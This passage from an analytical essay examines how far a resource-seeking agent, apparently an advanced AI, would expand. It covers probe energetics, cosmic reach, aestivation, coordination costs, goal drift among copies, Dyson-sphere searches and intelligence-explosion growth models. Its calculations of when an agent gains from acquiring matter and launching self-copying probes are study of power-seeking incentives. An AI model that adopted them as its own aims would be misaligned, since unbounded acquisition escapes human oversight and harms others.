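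They also assume that a fission rocket gets 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel, while current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the rocket equation gives a probe mass of about 3,400 tons instead of 35, and launching takes about two days instead of half an hour. This requires a hundred times more energy, but that is still very little for an agent that controls a star.

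Disassembling Mercury is probably the least realistic part of the schedule. Overcoming the planet's gravity would take at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If an additional tenth of that energy were released as heat at the surface, and the surface had to stay at or below 1,000 kelvins, radiating the heat away would take about 1,300 years. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* replicates the model and calls the disassembly unlikely, but it also tests alternatives such as mining asteroids and building the swarm closer to the Sun.

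Almost all of these changes raise the energy required from a very small amount to a moderate one. The most important assumption is that a machine can survive for millions or billions of years and then build an industrial base without help. An agent that can make such a machine can get enough energy from a single star to reach a large part of the universe, but plentiful launch energy is of little use to an agent that can't.

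### The most that anyone can reach

The space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between galaxies that gravity does not hold together will eventually double every 12 billion years. A signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the *affectable universe* and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond that distance.

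This is a strict upper limit. Growth also stops being cubic long before the agent reaches it, because the last reachable galaxies recede almost as fast as the probes advance. At light speed, an expansion would reach half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion.

Slower probes can reach fewer galaxies. One that maintains a tenth of light speed can reach only a tenth as far as light, and so a thousandth as many galaxies. A coasting probe does worse, because the expansion of space slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. If launched at half the speed of light, it can reach about 4 billion light-years. If it stopped along the way to refuel and then accelerated again, it could reach twice as far, and so about eight times as many galaxies.

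Slowing also explains part of the gap between Ord's 20 billion galaxies and the 4.1 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes reach. The rest arises because Armstrong and Sandberg take their density of galaxies from *A Map of the Universe*, which counts only bright ones.

The limit on reachable galaxies depends on the standard cosmological model being right. If dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, weakened enough over time, the number of reachable galaxies would have no finite limit. Ord doubts that this would give an agent unlimited resources, since most matter may decay before the agent arrives, and the agent would eventually run into other civilizations. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could tear apart galaxies and eventually atoms, leaving every agent a finite time to acquire and use resources.

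### What delay costs

Every year, about three galaxies move permanently out of reach. This sounds urgent, but it is only about one part in five billion of the total. By Ord's estimates, an expansion that starts late could still reach most of the galaxies unless the delay was very long:

| Delay before departure | Share of galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
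| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain. The proportions are nearly the same for slower probes, apart from this last stage.

Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion, or increases the chance of success by that much. A third of that speed gain would actually be enough, because the reachable volume depends on the cube of the speed. An agent that spent 1,300 years cooling Mercury before setting out would lose about 0.00003% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

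Delay also wastes starlight, and how much this matters depends on the agent's technology. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. An agent that can use only starlight permanently loses the light stars emit before it arrives, but one that can also drop matter into black holes gets about 5.7% of that matter's mass as light, so it loses little if the stars burn for a while first.

### Gathering early and computing late

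Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that an agent that wants as much computation as possible should collect resources early but wait a very long time to use them. They offer this *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the summer dormancy of some animals, as another possible answer to the Fermi paradox, in which advanced civilizations already exist but are waiting for the universe to get colder.

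The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits to correct errors, so an agent can do more computation per joule if it releases heat at a lower temperature. Over the long run, the coldest heat sink is the cosmic background radiation, which is now at 2.7 kelvins and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will fall below that of the constant, faint radiation from the cosmic horizon, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is now. On these figures, the mass of Earth alone could power more computation in the distant future than the whole observable universe could power today.

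The temperature floor also gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. Without it, postponing would always be better, so the agent would never compute anything. But with the floor, a finite store of energy is enough for only finitely many erasures. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilization in such a universe will eventually end, however carefully it rations its energy.

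The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit that no realistic machine would approach. At that temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues work out three cases for a computer of that size, and the table gives the gain in each over computing at today's background temperature.

| Operating temperature (kelvins) | What sets it | Gain per joule |
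|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Using up all ordinary matter within 10³³ years, before protons decay | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | Quantum errors, which further cooling would not reduce | 270 million |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | The radiation from the cosmic horizon | 10³⁰ |

Even the smallest gain is enormous, but it arrives slowly. If the background's temperature halves every 12 billion years, the value of a stored joule grows by about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. An agent with a higher discount rate would rather compute now. So would an agent with more than about one chance in 17 billion of losing its store each year, since a constant risk of loss has the same effect as a discount rate.

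Sandberg and colleagues reply that a dormant civilization might discount only the time it experiences, in which case a trillion-year sleep would not reduce the value it places on what comes after. They also expect mature civilizations to have removed most dangers and to keep backup copies. Even if sleeping removes impatience, some risk remains, so the plan still requires extraordinary security.

For an agent that values computation in proportion to its amount, waiting makes distant matter more valuable, because each kilogram will eventually support more computation. Waiting also makes modest goals easier to satisfy with nearby matter. A footnote in the paper suggests that a civilization with a bounded utility function might be content to stay in its own neighborhood and wait, though it would be at risk from others that expand.

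### The reply by Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept the Landauer limit but reject the premise that an agent must put its waste heat into the cosmic background. The universe is full of matter that is not yet at a uniform temperature, which can absorb the entropy from erased bits. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background. Negentropy is the difference between the entropy an agent's matter has now and the most it could have.

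A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an agent has two insulated blocks, one at 400 kelvins and one at 100, and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting heat into the colder block. When both blocks reach 250 kelvins, the agent has erased up to

ln(250²/(400 × 100))/(k ln 2) ≈ 4.7 × 10²² bits.

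This calculation does not depend on the temperature of the background radiation. The agent also still has all the heat, and it can run a second engine between the blocks and the sky once the sky is very cold. If it does, it will be able to make exactly 4.7 × 10²² fewer erasures later than if it had waited from the start, which is the number it has already made. Each erasure now therefore means one fewer later, whereas the aestivation hypothesis implies up to 10³⁰ fewer.

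Bennett and colleagues conclude that an agent has no reason to lie dormant before it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a uniform temperature. After that, it would gain by waiting for the background radiation to cool, although they are unsure whether this would hold in a more realistic cosmological model. Before it reaches that point, the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to acquire matter, including inert matter that would otherwise be useless. It could build insulated containers from such matter, enclose some of the background radiation and use that radiation as another place to put entropy.

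Their argument seems thermodynamically correct, but it applies only if the agent keeps its waste heat. A machine that radiates heat into space, as every proposed Dyson sphere does, gives up the gain it could have had from a colder sky, so the original argument for waiting still has force there. The dispute is about when to use resources, and both sides give the agent a reason to gather them early.

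### Where different agents stop

Armstrong and Sandberg's figures make it possible to estimate how far an impatient agent would send a probe. Launching two fission probes takes about 2 × 10²¹ joules. A swarm around a star like the Sun yields about 4 × 10³³ joules a year, and at a discount rate of 1%, a permanent income is worth 100 times its yearly amount. The gain is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the cost, which is enough to justify a delay of

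ln(2 × 10¹⁴)/0.01 ≈ 3,300 years.

At half the speed of light, the agent would send probes up to about 1,650 light-years. If the energy is useful only for computing answers to send home by radio, the limit is about 1,100 light-years. This limit holds for an agent that cares only about what happens on Earth and discounts at 1%, however cheap the probe is to run.

An agent that can use resources wherever it finds them would go farther by repeating short trips from star to star. But the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away, and no series of short trips can reach it. At half the speed of light, the journey takes five million years, and a 1% annual discount rate reduces the value of anything there by a factor of about 10²¹⁷⁰⁰. The agent would therefore stop after filling the Milky Way and perhaps some of its outskirts. The trip to Andromeda would be worthwhile only if the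 agent's discount rate were below about 0.001% a year.

A deadline also limits expansion, since an agent that needs results within a century has no use for a star that takes two centuries to reach. Gallow's agent, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, would never launch a probe.

For a patient agent that values resources in proportion to their amount and can use them anywhere, distance delays most gains by billions of years but does not prevent expansion. The ceiling on resources determines how much the agent finally gets. Because the affectable universe is shrinking, the agent has a reason to leave within the next few hundred million years, but hardly any reason to leave this century unless it expects rivals to get there first.

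For a patient agent whose goal requires its parts to stay in contact, the useful region is much smaller. A probe that travels more than about 8.2 billion light-years can never return or get a message home, and only about two billion galaxies lie within that range. Even these will lose contact with one another within about 150 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that an agent could bring home up to 2,705 times the mass of its own supercluster before then, but moving it would use up more than 90% of the matter the agent reached. The agent could avoid that loss by leaving the matter in place for distant copies of itself to use, but only if it could trust them to keep serving its goal after it could no longer correct them.

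## The cost of keeping a large system acting as one agent

An agent permanently loses contact only with copies in very distant galaxies, but staying in contact becomes difficult at much shorter distances. *Coordination cost* is the delay, energy, error and loss of control that come with making many parts or copies act as one agent. If this cost grew faster than the benefits of size, an agent would have a reason to stop expanding long before it ran out of matter.

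### Signal delay

A signal traveling at the speed of light takes about 42 milliseconds to cover a distance equal to Earth's diameter and about 1,000 seconds to cross the diameter of Earth's orbit. A processor with a 1-gigahertz clock completes about 4 × 10⁷ cycles in the first interval and about 10¹² in the second. Light travels 30 centimeters in one cycle, so a planet-sized computer can't work like a chip whose parts exchange results at every step.

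How much the distance between a large agent's parts matters depends on how soon the agent needs an answer. Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast the whole agent can respond. The human brain takes about 100 milliseconds to respond, partly because of its size and the speed of nerve signals. Light could travel 15,000 kilometers and back in that time, so a computer as wide as Earth could in principle respond as a whole about as quickly as a person. A computer that had to respond a million times faster could be at most 15 meters wide.

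A simple calculation shows what a distant computer adds. Suppose an agent has τ seconds to answer a question. It sends parts of the problem to the computers around it and waits for their results. A computer at distance *r* spends 2*r*/*c* seconds waiting for signals, where *c* is the speed of light, so it can work for only

τ − 2*r*/*c*

seconds. With one second to answer, a computer 75,000 kilometers away contributes half as much as one next door, and a computer 150,000 kilometers away contributes nothing. If the hardware is evenly spread, the total computation the agent can use grows as τ⁴, so twice as much time allows sixteen times as much computation.

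A deadline therefore limits how far away the computers working on a question can be, and the limit is tighter when they must exchange results many times. With a one-second deadline, the maximum distance is 150,000 kilometers for a single exchange and 150 kilometers for a thousand. If the question can wait a century and needs only one exchange, the agent can use computers nearly 50 light-years away.

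### Bandwidth, errors and agreement

Bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry per second, also becomes scarcer as a system grows. A region twice as wide holds eight times as much hardware but has only four times as much surface for signals to pass through, so each computer inside has half as much capacity for messages to the outside. A spacecraft full of memory devices could carry far more data than a radio beam, but it would arrive later.

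Noise adds to the delay. If a message sent across the diameter of Earth's orbit arrives damaged, the receiver has to wait about 2,000 seconds for a request to go out and a new copy to come back. The sender can include enough redundant data for the receiver to repair the message, but this uses more energy and bandwidth.

Reaching agreement is even harder. Suppose that copies of an agent on Earth and Mars share one budget and the link between them fails. They can keep spending and risk spending the same money twice, or wait and be unable to respond to local events. This is an example of the CAP theorem, which implies that when a link fails, a system can't guarantee both that its parts hold the same information and that they all keep working. The related FLP theorem shows that if messages can take any length of time and even one part may fail, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement,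 because the other parts can't tell whether a part that hasn't replied has failed or is only slow.

Takahashi notes that an agent can often avoid these problems by waiting for the failed part to recover or by dividing the budget in advance. The theorems limit how quickly a scattered system can be sure of responding, and Takahashi concludes that making more copies can't increase an agent's advantage over its rivals indefinitely. That seems right for contests that last seconds, but it has much less bearing on projects that last centuries.

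### Copies whose goals drift apart

Copies of an agent that start with the same goal may not keep it. Damage to the stored goal is the easiest cause to prevent. Suppose an agent stores its goal in three places, compares the three versions regularly and restores any that differs from the other two. If each version has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage between checks, the chance that two are damaged before the next check is about three in a trillion.

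Learning and redesign are harder to guard against, because the agent wants its copies to adapt to their surroundings. Two perfect copies can also conflict from the start when their goal refers to the agent itself. If the goal is "I should own as much as possible", each copy wants to take what the other has, whereas copies that want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible share the same goal.

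Let *q* be the probability that a distant copy stays loyal. A loyal copy is worth *v* to the original agent, a disloyal one does harm *h*, and making and sending a copy costs *k*. The agent gains from sending one only if

*qv* − (1 − *q*)*h* > *k*.

If *k* is close to zero, so that a disloyal copy is merely useless, almost any chance of loyalty is enough. If a disloyal copy does as much harm as a loyal one does good, *q* must be above 50%. If it does 99 times as much harm, *q* must be above 99%. Drift can therefore make further expansion a net loss for the agent, not just slow it down.

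The risk that copies drift from the original goal builds up when copies make further copies. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of keeping the goal, fewer than half of the copies still have it after 700 generations. An expansion that crossed the Milky Way in steps of ten light-years would take about 10,000 generations, and would need a rate of about 99.993% for half of the copies to keep the goal. An agent could reduce the number of generations by sending every probe from home, or design its copies to stop reproducing after a while. But once copies have drifted, the original agent's reasons no longer restrain them, so the expansion may continue without serving the agent that started it.

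### What limits the size of firms

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it through the market. He expected internal costs to rise as managers handled more transactions over a wider area and made more mistakes. He also expected inventions that make distant operations easier to organize, such as the telephone, to make firms larger.

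Oliver Williamson added a model of how control weakens in a hierarchy, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In a simplified version, each manager supervises ten people, and each layer carries out only 90% of what the layer above intended. With *n* layers below the top, the firm has 10ⁿ workers, each producing 0.9ⁿ of what a perfectly directed worker would. If a perfectly directed worker produces 1 and every worker costs 0.5, the profit before managers' pay is

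10ⁿ × (0.9ⁿ − 0.5).

Profit is highest with six layers and a million workers, and a seventh layer would make the firm unprofitable. If each layer lost only 5%, profit would peak at thirteen layers and ten trillion workers. A small improvement in control can therefore make this limit irrelevant on Earth.

Williamson later asked why a large firm can't do everything that several small firms can do, and more, by leaving its divisions alone and stepping in only when that would help. The puzzle resembles the earlier result that extra options can't hurt an agent that is free to ignore them. Williamson answered that top managers can't credibly promise to step in only when it helps, and that employees of a large firm have weaker incentives than owners of a small one.

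Much of this depends on employees having aims of their own. An agent that can copy itself could fill every post with a copy that already has its skills and its goal. It wouldn't need to recruit, train or motivate anyone, so control might weaken very little from layer to layer. But copying doesn't reduce signal delay, and if the copies' goals diverge, the agent faces the same problems as an employer.

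The comparison also fails because a limit on the size of firms doesn't limit how much the whole economy extracts. When a mining company becomes too large to manage, other companies can dig up the remaining ore. Similarly, an agent too large to act as one could divide into several that share its goal and together keep acquiring resources.

### City-states and empire-states

The strongest claims that growth would defeat itself come from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In a 2006 paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), he and Bradbury suggested that advanced civilizations would care mainly about computing efficiently. Since erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, they would move toward the cold edge of the galaxy and stop where matter became too scarce. They would stay compact, because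 an intelligent system may be too complex for its parts to work far from the whole.

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts two models of civilization. An "empire-state" spreads among the stars, using resources from an ever larger volume. A "city-state" stays in its home planetary system, perhaps with a few neighboring ones, and makes better use of the resources it has. Ćirković argues that growth beyond some critical size would tend to make a civilization less efficient because of delay, limited bandwidth and noise, but he does not calculate that size. He describes both models as oversimplified extremes and expects real civilizations to combine features of each.

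High efficiency at home is no reason for an agent to leave other stars alone, since the same methods would work there. The argument from efficiency would work if the agent had to run everything it owned as one system. Suppose each additional star made the whole system 1% less efficient. Total output would peak at about 100 stars and then fall, so an agent with 100 would lose output by adding another. But an agent that ran 1,000 stars separately would avoid this loss and get 1,000 times the output of one star.

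A compact system is also harder to keep cold. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, calculates that an object orbiting a star like the Sun would cool to 12 kelvins only at 550 times Earth's distance from the Sun. A joule can erase 25 times as many bits there as at room temperature, but a signal would take about six days to cross a ring of computers that size, compared with 1,000 seconds to cross Earth's orbit. An agent would therefore have to choose between a large, cold system that gets the most computation from each joule and a small, hot one that gives quick answers.

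### The argument about motives

Ćirković also argues that advanced civilizations would not want to expand. Living things spread because natural selection favored those that did, and he expects the urge to spread to fade in a civilization of machines or uploaded minds. He thinks such a civilization would prefer a digital world, which it could reshape at will, to a physical one. It could still watch the rest of the galaxy through telescopes and small probes.

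This claim is about goals and doesn't depend on signal delay. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that resources are useful would still hold without the biological urge, since a digital world also runs on energy and hardware. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that civilizations will try to improve their knowledge and intelligence as far as they can, which seems to be an open-ended goal that more resources would help with.

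Ćirković has a better reply for an agent with limited needs. The gravity of the dense remnant that a star leaves behind could supply at least ten times as much energy as the star's nuclear fusion. An agent that mainly wanted to last could therefore stay at home for a very long time. For an agent that always wants more, this extra energy is small compared with the energy of the other hundred billion or so stars in the galaxy.

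He adds a political reason for restraint. An empire needs large forces to expand, and someone could turn them against its own members. This coordination problem is real, and an agent that can't be sure of controlling its own probes would face it too. A city-state that relied on weapons for defense would face it on a smaller scale.

### Imports, independent copies and exceptions

An agent can stay compact and still acquire a great deal. Ćirković suggests that a city-state might bring resources home instead of settling where it finds them, so its computers would stay close together while its mines spread outward. But hauling matter between galaxies would use up most of it, and the agent would have to spread its computers out to cool them, which would bring back some of the communication delay. Transport and cooling therefore make imports less valuable with distance, but distant imports can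 still be worth collecting.

Distant copies may not need to communicate. If the agent wants as many paperclips as possible, a factory in another galaxy adds to the total even if no message from it arrives. The agent only has to send the goal once, with the probe. Communication delay therefore limits acquisition much less for such a goal than for one that requires results in one place.

Even if most civilizations stayed home, one exception might be enough to fill the galaxy. A reader raised this objection when the website Centauri Dreams described Ćirković's paper, and another predicted that disagreements would always lead some groups to leave. If each of 1,000 civilizations independently has a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that none expands is only about 1 in 23,000. Ćirković's explanation for the empty sky therefore needs a reason for restraint that applies to nearly every civilization,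 which a law of physics could provide but a common preference probably could not.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model what they call "grabby" civilizations. A grabby civilization keeps expanding, visibly changes the regions it controls, keeps civilizations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. The model has three parameters: how often these civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one arising increases with time.

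The argument about grabby civilizations starts from the premise that humans seem to have appeared very early. If intelligent life requires several unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce intelligent life. Most civilizations should then arise much later than ours, around stars that live longer than the Sun. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are early, because they would fill the universe and prevent later civilizations from arising.

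Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they would already have reached most places from which we could see them.

The model also allows for a large number of quiet civilizations. At a middle estimate, quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in the Milky Way. Most civilizations could therefore choose not to expand, and the few that did could still fill much of the universe. But the model assumes that some civilizations expand, so it can't show that expansion is worthwhile. One civilization's expansion also wouldn't give a particular agent elsewhere a reason to expand, unless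 the agent feared losing resources to it.

### Searches for waste heat

The waste heat from a Dyson sphere would appear as infrared light, so astronomers can look for stars and galaxies that give off more of it than expected. Most recent searches use data from WISE, a NASA infrared telescope.

*Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022) counted the stars whose colors a partial Dyson sphere could explain. Many of these stars probably just have dust around them, so the counts are upper limits. *Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) then looked for individual candidates.

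Other searches cover whole galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith and colleagues, 2015) looked for galaxies with extreme infrared emission. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) calculated an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat from its brightness. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) modeled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole to check for unexplained heat.

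| Search | Sample | Structures considered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suazo and colleagues, 2022 | 270,000 stars within 330 light-years | About 300 K, capturing 90% of the starlight | Fewer than 2 in 100,000 stars |
| Suazo and colleagues, 2022 | 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years | About 300 K, capturing 90% of the starlight | Fewer than 8 in 10,000 stars |
| Suazo and colleagues, 2024 | 5 million stars, 320,000 with usable data | 100–700 K, capturing at least 10% | Seven candidates |
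| Griffith and colleagues | 100,000 galaxies | Converting most starlight to mid-infrared heat | None above 85%; 50 could be above 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | About 300 K, at least 21% of the Milky Way's light output | At most 0.016% of galaxies |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | Above about 100 K, capturing 25% of the starlight | None; fewer than 2.6% of galaxies |

The small study by Curtis and colleagues is the most careful of the galaxy searches. They added artificial signals to their data and could detect a swarm capturing 4% to 5% of the starlight in a galaxy that forms few new stars. In a dusty spiral, a swarm had to capture about 20% to be detected. Curtis and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues assume the same total starlight for every galaxy and exclude galaxies with certain infrared colors that a real swarm might also have. Huang and colleagues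 found that including those galaxies hardly changed their limits.

So far, follow-up studies have weakened the case for the individual candidates. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – III*, studied the seven candidates and three similar stars, and found that they were ordinary red dwarfs, with no clear explanation for the extra infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, then observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star, too close to it in the sky for WISE to separate the two. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reports another unexplained case, which could still be due to warm dust or a hidden background source.

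### Restraint or absence

If a search finds no large, warm structures, that limits how common they can be but doesn't show why they are rare. Let λ be the fraction of galaxies that contain an advanced civilization, and let *p* be the chance that such a civilization captures enough starlight for the search to detect. The search limits only the product λ*p*, which Huang and colleagues' result puts below about 1.6 in 10,000. Advanced civilizations could exist in one of every ten galaxies if only one civilization in a thousand captures that much starlight, or in one of every 10,000 galaxies if all of them do.

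A civilization that stayed in its home star system would be far too faint for the galaxy searches to detect. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, using their method to look for humanity. The astronomer could confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light-years, which would mean collecting about 10²⁰ times as much solar power as we now collect in space. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun alone would be about a tenth as bright as necessary.

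Expansion might also leave signs that these searches miss. Hanson and colleagues allow that grabby civilizations may change their regions only subtly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar point, that a lack of bright galaxy-wide civilizations does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Garrett points out that most searches cover only about 100 to 600 kelvins, while a civilization devoted to efficient computing might run at 5 to 28. (Very cold structures that enclose entire galaxies do seem to be ruled out. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by the astronomer Brian Lacki that covered about three million galaxies and found none.)

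A civilization that used little energy would be hard to see, but efficiency alone would not hide it. However efficient a computer is, it still has to release the energy it uses as heat. Garrett calculates that, at 345 gigahertz, a frequency existing telescopes can observe, a structure at 10 kelvins would be fourteen times as bright as one at 30 kelvins radiating the same power. This counts against Ćirković's view that efficient civilizations would be nearly invisible because visible energy is wasted energy.

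A search must be able to detect a civilization that stayed at home to tell whether civilizations are absent or just choose not to expand. Garrett estimates that existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal about 10²⁰ watts of cold waste heat, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Finding an old structure around one star, surrounded by untouched stars, would be good evidence that some civilizations stop expanding. Finding none would suggest that there are few such civilizations nearby, at least of the kind that run large, cold computers.

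## Bottlenecks and diminishing returns in production

An agent has to build an industry long before it is large enough for its waste heat to be detectable from another star. In growth economists' models, output comes from capital (machines, buildings and computers), labor and ideas, and people turn part of the output into more capital. This makes accumulation a loop that can speed up, level off or stop, depending on how much each round adds.

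### Machines and their upkeep

Suppose an agent with a fixed workforce produces √K units of output a year from K machines. One unit of output can become one new machine, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. With 100 machines, the agent produces 10 units and uses 5 for replacements, leaving a surplus of 5. Another machine would add about 0.05 units a year and need 0.05 in upkeep, so an agent that wants the largest surplus stops at 100. It could keep growing, but at 400 machines replacements would use up all 20 units of its output.

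Better ideas change how many machines the agent wants. If they made every machine twice as productive, the agent would want 400 machines and have a surplus of 20.

The stopping point disappears if machines can also do the work. Suppose each machine can build a quarter of a new machine per year without help. After wear, the stock grows 20% a year until land, energy or materials run short. Trammell and Korinek, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically even if nothing else changed. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Diminishing returns to machines therefore depend on some other input staying fixed, and much of the debate is about whether any input will.

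### The equation for producing ideas

Ideas have diminishing returns of their own. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The growth rate of technology is Ȧ/A = δL^λ/A^β, where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it increases, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, represents ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology improves, and if β is 1, it halves each time A doubles. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers, which a growing population has supplied so far.

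AI could supply them instead. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power devoted to research, so that the amount of AI labor is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Each improvement in efficiency now also adds researchers. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Feedback from AI labor therefore speeds up growth only if duplication is mild enough and ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. The table shows three cases in which computing power is fixed and efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows 10% a year.

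| λ | β | Growth rate once efficiency has doubled | Efficiency after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.1% | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.3% | 2,150 |

In the last case, efficiency becomes infinite after 33 years and four months. Nobody has measured the exponents precisely, and small differences in them greatly change the outcome.

An agent in the last case could get about 2,000 times as much research labor without acquiring any chips, so it might put off acquiring hardware while it improved its software. More computing power would still help it, because with λ at 0.8, doubling C makes progress 74% faster at every level of efficiency.

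### The time around the loop

In the equation, each improvement contributes to the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and test the next system first. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether capability can become infinite at a finite date.

He proves that this happens only if the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit before the date, and the gains add up to an infinite total. A finite total time requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, there is an asymptote even if round *n* adds only 1/*n*.

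Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff. AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. Speed then stays finite but still grows extremely fast. The first four doublings take three years and nine months, and after that speed doubles every three months, which multiplies it by 16 each year. By the end of year ten, the computers are more than 500 million times as fast as they were at the start.

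Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each loop of improvement. Redesigning the software around an AI model may take seconds, training a better model may take months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines may take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones kept up. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI shortened the loop, settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually level off.

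It could level off at several points. He lists limits on training data, silicon chips, neural networks and intelligence itself, and adds that a system might stall earlier because of its own size or complexity, a problem similar to the coordination costs of a large agent. The most important limit for resource acquisition is the maximum intelligence attainable from a given amount of resources. An agent that reaches it can become more capable only by acquiring more matter and energy.

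### Two inputs, one of them fixed

A *bottleneck* is an input that output cannot do without and that other inputs replace poorly. A simple formula with two inputs shows how one works:

Y = 2KL/(K + L).

Y is output, K might be computers, and L might be skilled technicians. With one unit of each input, output is 1. In the table, L stays at 1 while K rises. The last two columns show how fast output rises with a small addition of each input.

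| K | Output | Value of more K | Value of more L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| Without limit | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Raising K without end only doubles output. The value of more K falls to zero, while the value of more L rises fourfold.

Suppose a unit of K costs 0.02 and a unit of L costs 1. When the agent has one unit of each, more L is worth only 0.5 per unit, so it isn't worth buying. As the agent acquires K, the value of more L rises, passing its cost at about 2.4 units of K and reaching 1.62 at nine units. The agent stops acquiring K at that point because more K would be worth only what it costs. The bottleneck therefore removes the agent's reason to acquire more K while strengthening its reason to acquire L.

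If the agent can increase both inputs together, its returns don't diminish. Ten units of each produce 10 units of output, and a thousand of each produce 1,000. A bottleneck stops an agent only if the scarce input is fixed, or if getting more of it or finding a substitute uses more resources than it adds.

Bottlenecks also make some losses much worse than others. With nine units of K and one of L, losing half of K reduces output by 9%, but losing half of L reduces it by 47%. An agent in that position has far more reason to protect its technicians than its spare computers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about society: when every link in a chain matters, someone who damages a single link can do severe harm.

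### How easily one input replaces another

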